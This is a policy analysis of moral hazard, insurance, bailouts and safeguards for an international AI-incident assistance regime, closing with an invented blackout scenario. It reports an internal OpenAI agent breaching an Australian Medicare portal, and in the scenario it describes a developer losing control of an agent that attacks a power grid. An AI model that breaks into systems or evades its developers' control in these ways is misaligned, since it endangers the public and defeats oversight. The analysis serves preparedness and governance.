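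Containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND on cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They add that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and that developers' safety plans contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

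### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents tabled in parliament, which show that the agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

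OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation first, but it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

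OpenAI therefore missed the breach for up to eight weeks and took at least four more weeks to report it. An offer of foreign help to Australia would not have shortened either delay, because a government can't ask for help with a breach it doesn't know about.

This is good evidence of late notice, but weak evidence on whether aid makes anyone careless. There is no sign that expecting a foreign rescue led OpenAI to test its agent less thoroughly or Australia to neglect its portal. No one seems to have tested that effect directly for AI. A researcher would need to compare states or developers that could count on help to similar ones that couldn't, and no standing international scheme exists that would allow the comparison.

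The breach shows why moral hazard should be assessed separately for states and developers. Australia could have fixed the flaw in its portal and read its email more often, but it couldn't have improved the safeguards on an agent that an American company was testing. Promising Australia help could therefore weaken only its own precautions, which it needs against human hackers anyway.

Who pays after a breach matters more for OpenAI's behaviour than for Australia. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and committed money to Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. If the US government had paid for these instead, Australia would have been just as well off, but OpenAI would have had less reason to prevent the next breach.

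### Why governments have little reason to relax

In the earlier example, a state stopped spending 6 on prevention once aid covered more than 25% of a possible loss of 100. Recovery aid is unlikely to cover that share of the loss from an AI catastrophe that kills many people, because money can't replace most of what is lost.

Containment aid is different because it can prevent deaths that nobody could compensate for. If responders were certain to reduce the loss from 100 to 70, the state would not invest, as with the free help in the nuclear example. But it would still invest if their chance of success were below about 83%, and nobody can promise odds that high against a kind of emergency that responders have hardly ever faced. If responders improved enough to reduce the loss to 20, even a one-in-three chance of success would stop the state from investing.

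Governments may also be reluctant to ask for help, for the same reasons that they often stay silent about droughts. After an AI incident they might have a further reason, since a request could mean letting foreign specialists into government networks. A minister who would rather hide an incident than report it can't be relying on foreign help.

Moral hazard could still arise in routine matters. A small country might skip tests of its backups because it expects a friendly neighbour to restore its systems. It might also share a response team with that neighbour instead of training its own, but that could be a sensible way to pool resources rather than carelessness.

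### Why developers are the bigger worry

A developer that releases a system months before its rivals keeps the profits, while much of any damage falls on people outside the company. Courts can correct this by making the developer pay for the damage, but only up to what it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.

Suppose a developer faces the same choice as the state in the nuclear example. Spending 6 on safety cuts the chance of 100 in damage from 10% to 2%, and foreign help that costs 10 would reduce the damage by 30. The table shows how much the safety spending saves the developer on average if courts make it pay for the damage, up to the limit of what it can afford. The developer invests only if this saving is more than 6.

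| | No help | Free help | Help that the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay in full | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Developer has only 30 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The poorer developer neglects safety whether or not it expects free help, because it would never pay for more than 30 of the damage. Refusing help would hurt the victims without making the developer more careful. Like the state in the nuclear example, the richer developer neglects safety if help is free but invests in safety if it expects to be charged.

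Competition can lead even a rich developer to skip safety work. If the work also delays a product and loses the developer 3 in sales to a rival, it costs the developer 9 in total and saves it only 8. The work is still worth doing for society, because the rival gains those sales and so much of the 3 is not a social loss. The developer would skip the work even if it expected no rescue.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the insurance researcher Cristian Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or gone bankrupt if investors were scared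 off. These answers are based on the companies' finances in mid-2025, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic were changing fast.

Trout concludes that inability to pay isn't the main problem for the largest developers. That is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but the test measures what insurance could fix rather than how bad a catastrophe could be. Trout elsewhere cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Damage on that scale would put every AI company in the bottom row of the table.

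### Can insurance reduce harm despite moral hazard?

Trout's framework sets out when insurance can reduce harm even though it creates moral hazard, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

Even without insurance, a company may take too little care because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, expects a government bailout, is racing its competitors or is overconfident. Insurance reduces its care further, which is the moral hazard. But insurers also increase care by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more, refusing to cover the riskiest and paying for safety research. If this increases care by more than moral hazard reduces it, insurance leads to less harm overall. This can happen only if the company was taking too little care to begin with, since insurers can't improve on the right amount.

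Suppose the law requires the poorer developer in the table to insure the full 100. A fair premium is 10 without the safety work and 2 with it, so the work now saves the developer 8 instead of 2.4, and it invests. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the developer has done the work. Otherwise it charges the same premium either way, the work saves the developer nothing, and insurance makes the developer even less careful than before.

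Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm people who aren't an AI company's customers, since those people can't punish an unsafe product by buying another one. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together, so that each has a reason to stop the others from cutting corners. Most developers wouldn't buy enough cover voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it.

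Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI companies' existing incentives are so poor that insurers have a lot of room to improve them. The companies are racing for an enormous market. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its competitors, and one company's accident could ruin the reputation of them all. A big enough disaster would bankrupt them, and young companies tend to neglect unlikely dangers. On this view, the carelessness that insurance adds matters less than how careless the companies already are.

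The main evidence comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The inspections now affect premiums, and serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%. By the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in every 20,000.

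But the operators already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island happened, and government inspectors deserve some of the credit for what followed. Reactors also change much more slowly than AI systems, so insurers have time to learn what makes a reactor safe. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer. After some computer breaches, insurers have supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the insured company to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer has to pay but makes another breach more likely.

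Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research. The framework is theoretical, supported by analogies with other industries, and doesn't estimate how large any of the effects would be for AI.

The argument also doesn't justify free foreign aid. Insurance can improve safety because the insurer charges for risk and inspects its customers, but a government that sends responders to a neighbouring country neither charges the developer for risk nor inspects it. Existing distortions reduce the worry about moral hazard only because a developer that already neglects safety can't neglect it much more.

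### Would governments rescue AI companies?

A developer's expectations of its own government probably matter more than any promise from foreign states. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the US government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", but that he didn't want or expect it to write the insurance policies (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

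Three weeks later, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* reports, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." The two statements are compatible, since someone can expect a rescue without asking for one. Moral hazard depends on the expectation, though Altman's earlier remark doesn't show that it made OpenAI less careful.

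Opposition to AI bailouts has grown. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer warns of a speculative bubble in AI and urges policymakers to prepare to refuse AI companies' demands. In October 2026, House Democrats introduced a resolution that would leave failing AI companies to the ordinary bankruptcy process, according to the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union (2026). The Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

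These campaigns are about a financial collapse, not a dangerous incident, but they suggest a distinction between protecting the public and rescuing the company. A government could send responders to shut down a company's runaway agents and still let the company go bankrupt. Because the shareholders would lose their money, this kind of help encourages carelessness much less than help that keeps the company in business.

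It's doubtful that a government would keep a promise not to bail out an AI company if hospitals or the armed forces depended on the company's systems. Such a promise is easy to make in 2026 but harder to keep in a crisis, and donors face the same problem with neglected levees. Trout notes that both American parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security. The government could also bail out a company indirectly, through cheap loans or generous contracts.

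However, developers have reasons to doubt that they would be treated leniently. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little sign of charity towards the companies responsible, even though they relied on the government's emergency services. Public anger could also lead to a crackdown instead of a bailout. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, nearly all of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years, including those of uninvolved companies.

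If governments are going to rescue people from AI disasters anyway, they could charge AI developers for it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that governments cover the risks that are too large for private insurers and charge developers fees based on how risky they are. These fees would be hard to set. Trout's later paper acknowledges that the US government has struggled to price flood insurance and charges essentially flat rates for its terrorism and nuclear schemes, so careful companies get no discount. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds instead, which would leave the pricing to investors who lose money if the disaster happens.

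Private insurance against AI damage may be getting harder to find. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). But Wolff said in an interview with EconoFact (2026) that most insurers had not excluded AI from their general liability policies. Both can be true because the 80% figure covers only insurers that requested exclusions. If exclusions spread, victims will depend more on the developer's own assets, and governments will face more pressure to help.

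### A regional incident and a global one

The four conditions under which a promise of rescue weakens prevention are easier to meet when an incident stays within one region.

| | Regional incident | Global incident |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government expect help? | Probably, since other states have people to spare | Probably not much, since likely helpers are in trouble too |
| Is the help large compared with the loss? | It can be, if the loss is mostly money and interrupted services | Unlikely, if many people die or containment fails |
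| Does help come however careless the state was? | Usually | Yes for containment, because helpers protect themselves |
| Does it rescue those who decide how much care to take? | Ministers partly, and the developer if nobody bills it | Hardly, since they suffer with everyone else |

Suppose an AI agent wipes a small country's pension records. Almost all of the loss is work that specialists can redo from old files, and foreign teams do half of it for free. This help covers well over the 25% of the loss at which the state in the example stops paying for prevention, so moral hazard is a real possibility. It is tolerable, though, because the damage is limited and the helpers can send a bill. Developers could pay for some large incidents too. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which did not involve an AI developer, cost about $10 billion worldwide, and several AI companies could pay that.

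In a global catastrophe, there may be no unaffected state with specialists to lend. The developer's home country also has a stronger reason to prevent the catastrophe than its share of the damage might suggest. If it bears a quarter of a loss of 100, prevention saves it only 2, so it won't spend the 6 that prevention costs. If the total loss is 1,000, its share is 250 and prevention saves it 20. A state that believed those figures would regulate its developers for its own sake, whatever help it expected.

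The exception is a state that has reckless developers but expects a stronger power to shut down their systems in time. If such rescues came to look reliable, this could become the most serious form of moral hazard between states, because the stronger power couldn't credibly threaten not to intervene.

For now, disbelief in the risk is probably a greater danger than reliance on foreign help. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the company most willing to race ahead may well be the one that most underestimates the risk. Executives and ministers who think the chance is close to zero will skip precautions whether or not foreign help is available.

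## What safeguards would an AI assistance regime need?

In the autumn of 2026, governments began to agree on ways to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. They have settled much less about who would help a state that gave such a warning.

### What governments have agreed so far

Nine national leaders and the heads of nine AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November (Government.nl, 2026). The leaders represented Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks" and saw value in classifying incidents the same way. On assistance, they recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope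 could be".

Other parts of the declaration would make assistance easier. Developers committed to building ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the agent in the Medicare breach was internal. Governments accepted that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

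This is a diplomatic statement rather than a treaty, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The list of signatories is still changing. Canada's version named six governments and ten companies and left the list open, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

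Neither the United States nor China appears on the Dutch list, but on 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system between the two countries to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The talks left out export controls on AI chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

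Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea within a week. The White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "SI", short for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed the channel, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

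By mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

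Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). China's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, and Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

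Before the September agreement, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that without agencies that could set thresholds and authorise the next steps, leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process". That phrase fairly describes what the two countries have announced so far.

The disaster treaty that governments will start negotiating in Manila in January could fill part of the gap. The International Law Commission's draft defines a disaster by its effects, such as widespread deaths or large-scale damage that seriously disrupts society, so a bad enough AI incident could qualify. But the draft wouldn't oblige other states to help, and it doesn't cover questions specific to AI, such as who may use a borrowed model.

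### Which incidents need an international response?

The missing thresholds are the easiest gap to fill, because researchers have already drafted some. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. An official would go through them in order:

1. Causation. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Scope. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
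3. Immediate escalation. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons? Did its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak? Did its developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should judge them together?
5. Harm. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
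6. Spread. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Irreversibility. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or lend some capacity, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

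Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI clearly played a part. For example, a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI met the criteria for immediate escalation.

The thresholds worked less well for harm that builds up slowly. At the peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour. A single image would score only 2 or 3 for severity, so the case escalated only because the fourth criterion let officials consider all the images together. It reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine categories, so the result seems to have depended on the researchers' judgment as well as their written thresholds.

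The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the results, so the test is a useful trial run but does not prove that officials in different countries would agree. Ten incidents are also too few to show how often the criteria would raise false alarms.

Their criticism of existing laws is more convincing. Under California's SB 53, a leak of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. By then the best time to contain it may have passed. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. An AI alert system needs similar triggers that don't depend on harm having already occurred.

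None of the eight criteria covers whether the affected state can cope alone. That makes sense for deciding whom to warn, but a regime that hands out scarce specialists would have to consider this as well.

### What each safeguard costs

Every safeguard below has been tried in some form elsewhere, and each has a drawback.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
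| Containment aid without preconditions | States ask too late and the incident spreads | Nuclear assistance, which states can request whatever their safety record | Careless states get help too |
| Recovery aid tied to earlier safety standards | Governments neglect precautions | The IMF's Flexible Credit Line | Citizens suffer for their government's neglect |
| Cost-sharing by origin | A government ignores the harm its developers do abroad | The nuclear Assistance Convention | Disputes over where an incident began |
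| Charges on developers | Companies leave others to pay for the damage | Levies on oil companies for victims of tanker spills | Fees may not reflect risk |
| Independent verification | States exaggerate or invent incidents | Uganda's recount of refugees | Delay, and outsiders see sensitive systems |
| Published allocation criteria | Helpers favour their allies | Parametric insurance | Rules fit unexpected cases badly |
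| Pooled funds | Donors use aid to buy influence | The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund | Donors lose control and credit, and may give less |
| Audits of use | Officials divert the aid | The World Food Programme's reforms in Ethiopia | Staff, time and money |

The most important safeguard is to treat containment and recovery differently. Helpers can't credibly refuse to stop an incident that threatens them, so making containment aid depend on a safety test would only waste time. But they can refuse to pay for a new data centre six months later. In borderline cases, aid could be treated as containment if the harm would continue or spread without it. Borrowed servers that keep a hospital running would count as containment, while servers that replace an old tax database would count as recovery.

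Recovery aid should depend only on precautions that the state controls. These could include tested backups, a way to run power stations without the internet, and an emergency contact who answers at night. Australia would have failed the last of these because its inbox was checked only once a day. A country with its own AI developers should also have to show that it supervises them, but a country without any should not be penalised for flaws in a model built abroad.

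Sharing costs by country of origin is harder for AI incidents than for reactor accidents, because an AI incident may involve a model trained in one country, running on servers in a second, for a customer in a third. The country that regulates the developer is usually the best choice for country of origin, because it could have required better safeguards.

But charging that country enough to change its behaviour would be difficult. In the running example, if 80 of the loss of 100 falls abroad, prevention costs the home country 6 and saves it only 1.6. Prevention would be worth the cost to that country only if it had to repay more than 55 of the 80, and few governments would sign a treaty on those terms.

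Charging developers directly is more promising. But a bankrupt developer can't pay after an incident, so a regime would also need to collect a levy in advance. The oil levy compensates victims but doesn't reward care, because it depends on how much oil a company receives by sea, not on how safely the oil is shipped. A levy based only on an AI company's revenue would have the same weakness.

Published criteria and pooled funds prevent favouritism only if nobody can override them. The American president, for example, can ignore FEMA's damage thresholds. Pooling also works better for money than for people, because donors no longer own the money they have contributed, while specialists still work for a company or government that can recall them.

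### When conditions discourage early requests

A regime that punishes carelessness gives careless governments a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a government finds an AI agent spreading through its networks. If it asks for help at once, it loses 30 units. If it tries to deal with the agent secretly, it has a 60% chance of succeeding and losing 20, and a 40% chance of failing, being found out and losing 100. It would lose 52 on average by keeping the incident secret, so it asks for help.

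Now suppose the government had neglected the agreed standards, and the regime would charge it 40 for this if the incident came to light. The charge could be a bill or a loss of recovery aid.

| Rule | Average cost of asking at once | Average cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 30 | 52 |
| Charge of 40 | 70 | 68 |
| Charge of 40, halved for prompt notice | 50 | 68 |
| Charge of 40, and whistleblowers expose half of the secret successes | 70 | 80 |

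If the government must pay the full charge, it keeps quiet, and its neighbours face a 40% chance of an uncontained agent. A discount for prompt notice leads the government to ask for help again.

A careless government pays a larger charge on average with the discount than without it. Under the full charge, it hides the incident and pays the 40 only if it gets caught, which comes to 16 on average. With the discount, it reports the incident and pays 20 every time. Its total cost still falls, from 68 to 50, because help arrives early. It therefore has somewhat less reason to prevent incidents, and the regime has to decide whether faster warnings are worth that, as they almost certainly are for an incident that could spread around the world.

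Protecting whistleblowers makes secrecy less likely to succeed. The Paris signatories committed to secure channels for them. This keeps the full charge in place, but it depends on employees taking a personal risk, and it would help least in countries where officials punish leaks most severely.

A regime could also penalize poor precautions before an incident. If inspectors find untested backups, the state loses part of its entitlement to recovery aid that year, whether or not an incident occurs. Reporting an incident then reveals nothing new about the state's precautions. But states have to let the inspectors in, and some would rather go without recovery aid.

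Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. An AI regime could likewise bar its billing office from using what a government told the responders. The office would then have to collect its own evidence, which would be slow, and a careless state might avoid the charge.

The discount for prompt notice is probably the best starting point, because it doesn't depend on brave employees or consent to inspection. However, "prompt" needs a clear definition. To prevent delays like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach, the notice period should start when anyone responsible first records an incident, not when a minister hears about it. There should be no penalty for an honest false alarm.

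### When the help itself is dangerous

Tents and food have little military use, but a strong AI model or thousands of advanced chips could be very valuable to a rival. A state that can't buy them might invent an attack to borrow them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models and the future of chip export controls among the open issues for the new dialogue. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reports, so it is unlikely to lend the same chips in response to a phone call asking for help.

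Helpers can mostly avoid this problem by providing results instead of tools. They can run the model on their own servers, give it only tasks related to the emergency, and send back the repaired software. If a state needs computing capacity, they can offer ordinary servers, which are enough to restore hospital records but poorly suited to training advanced AI.

Results can also be dangerous, because a flaw that a model finds in one country's power grid can be used to attack every other grid with the same software. The nuclear Assistance Convention's confidentiality rule would be a mistake here. Helpers should have to tell the software's maker about the flaw, and then tell its other users as soon as a fix is ready.

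The requesting state also takes a risk, because responders may see maps of its grid, its passwords and perhaps traces of its own spying, and no agreement can make them forget what they saw. The state could choose its helpers from an agreed list, insist on a team from several countries, and have its own engineers type every command while the foreign responders advise. These safeguards slow the work, but without them a government that fears foreign spies may wait to ask for help until the damage is beyond its control.

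The hardest problem is that a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, have most of the expertise. The developer whose system caused the harm may play it down, and its competitors have a reason to exaggerate it. A country on bad terms with both Washington and Beijing might get no expert help at all. An assistance regime could sign contracts in advance with several developers, so that its own staff could use their models in an emergency. But governments can forbid their companies to export a service, so the developers' governments would have to sign as well.

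### An invented request

At 2 a.m. on a winter Monday, circuit breakers start to open across a country of eight million people, cutting power to three million. When engineers close the breakers, new commands open others within seconds. The commands adapt faster than a person could type, so the engineers suspect an AI agent is sending them. The country shares power lines with two neighbours.

At 5 a.m. the energy ministry notifies the regime's duty officer and asks for responders, a strong model to search the grid's software for flaws, and 5,000 advanced AI chips for a month.

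The officer goes through the eight criteria. AI is a likely but unproven cause. A foreign military might be responsible, which could put the incident outside the rules, but she assumes for now that it isn't. She asks the main developers whether any of them has lost control of an agent, since a yes would settle the matter. By 6 a.m. none has replied, and she knows of no similar incidents. But a blackout on this scale in winter is severe harm, and it could spread along the shared power lines, so she escalates. The country has only four specialists who know the control software, so it clearly needs help.

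By 8 a.m. analysts in two other countries are reading the grid's records over a secure link. They run a strong model on their own servers, and by evening it has found the flaw. The country's engineers install the fix, and the analysts warn the software's maker. The officer refuses the 5,000 chips because the response doesn't need them. A neighbouring country instead lends a few dozen ordinary servers for hospital records, and power returns on Wednesday.

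The responders saw the attack themselves while doing their work, which partly verifies the claim. Satellite images of city lights support the figure of three million. A panel of specialists from uninvolved countries then spends three weeks tracing the agent to a foreign developer, which had lost control of it during an internal test. The panel also finds that the grid company had left its control network connected to the internet, against the regime's standards.

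The response cost $10 million and the damage comes to $200 million. Under its published scale, the regime covers 50% of the damage for a state that met the standards, 10% for one that didn't, and 25% for one that didn't but gave prompt notice. This country fell short of the standards, but its ministry reported the attack within three hours, so it gets 25%, or $50 million.

The fund bills the developer for this and for the response. If the developer has gone bankrupt, its home country pays half of the bill.

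| Who pays, in millions of dollars | Developer can pay | Developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting state | 150 | 150 |
| Developer | 60 | 0 |
| Developer's home country | 0 | 30 |
| Pooled fund | 0 | 30 |

The requesting state can still sue the developer for its remaining $150 million, but the developer will argue that the exposed network made the damage worse. The 25% share also gives the state a reason to be careful, because it is below the 30% limit for unqualified states in the earlier flood example.

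Six months later, auditors check that the $50 million went to repairs in every damaged region, not only in those that support the government. They also compare the helpers' access records with the tasks they agreed to do, in case someone copied maps of the grid.

Small changes to the story would have made the outcome worse. If the agent had run on a model that anyone can download, the fund might have been able to bill only the person who set it loose. If the ministry had waited until Thursday, its share would have fallen to 10%, and its neighbours might have lost power too.

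The $30 million bill to the developer's home country is the one most likely to go unpaid. That country may well be one of the few with the experts and models the regime needs for the next emergency. Its government would know this, and the other members might decide that keeping its help mattered more than collecting the $30 million.
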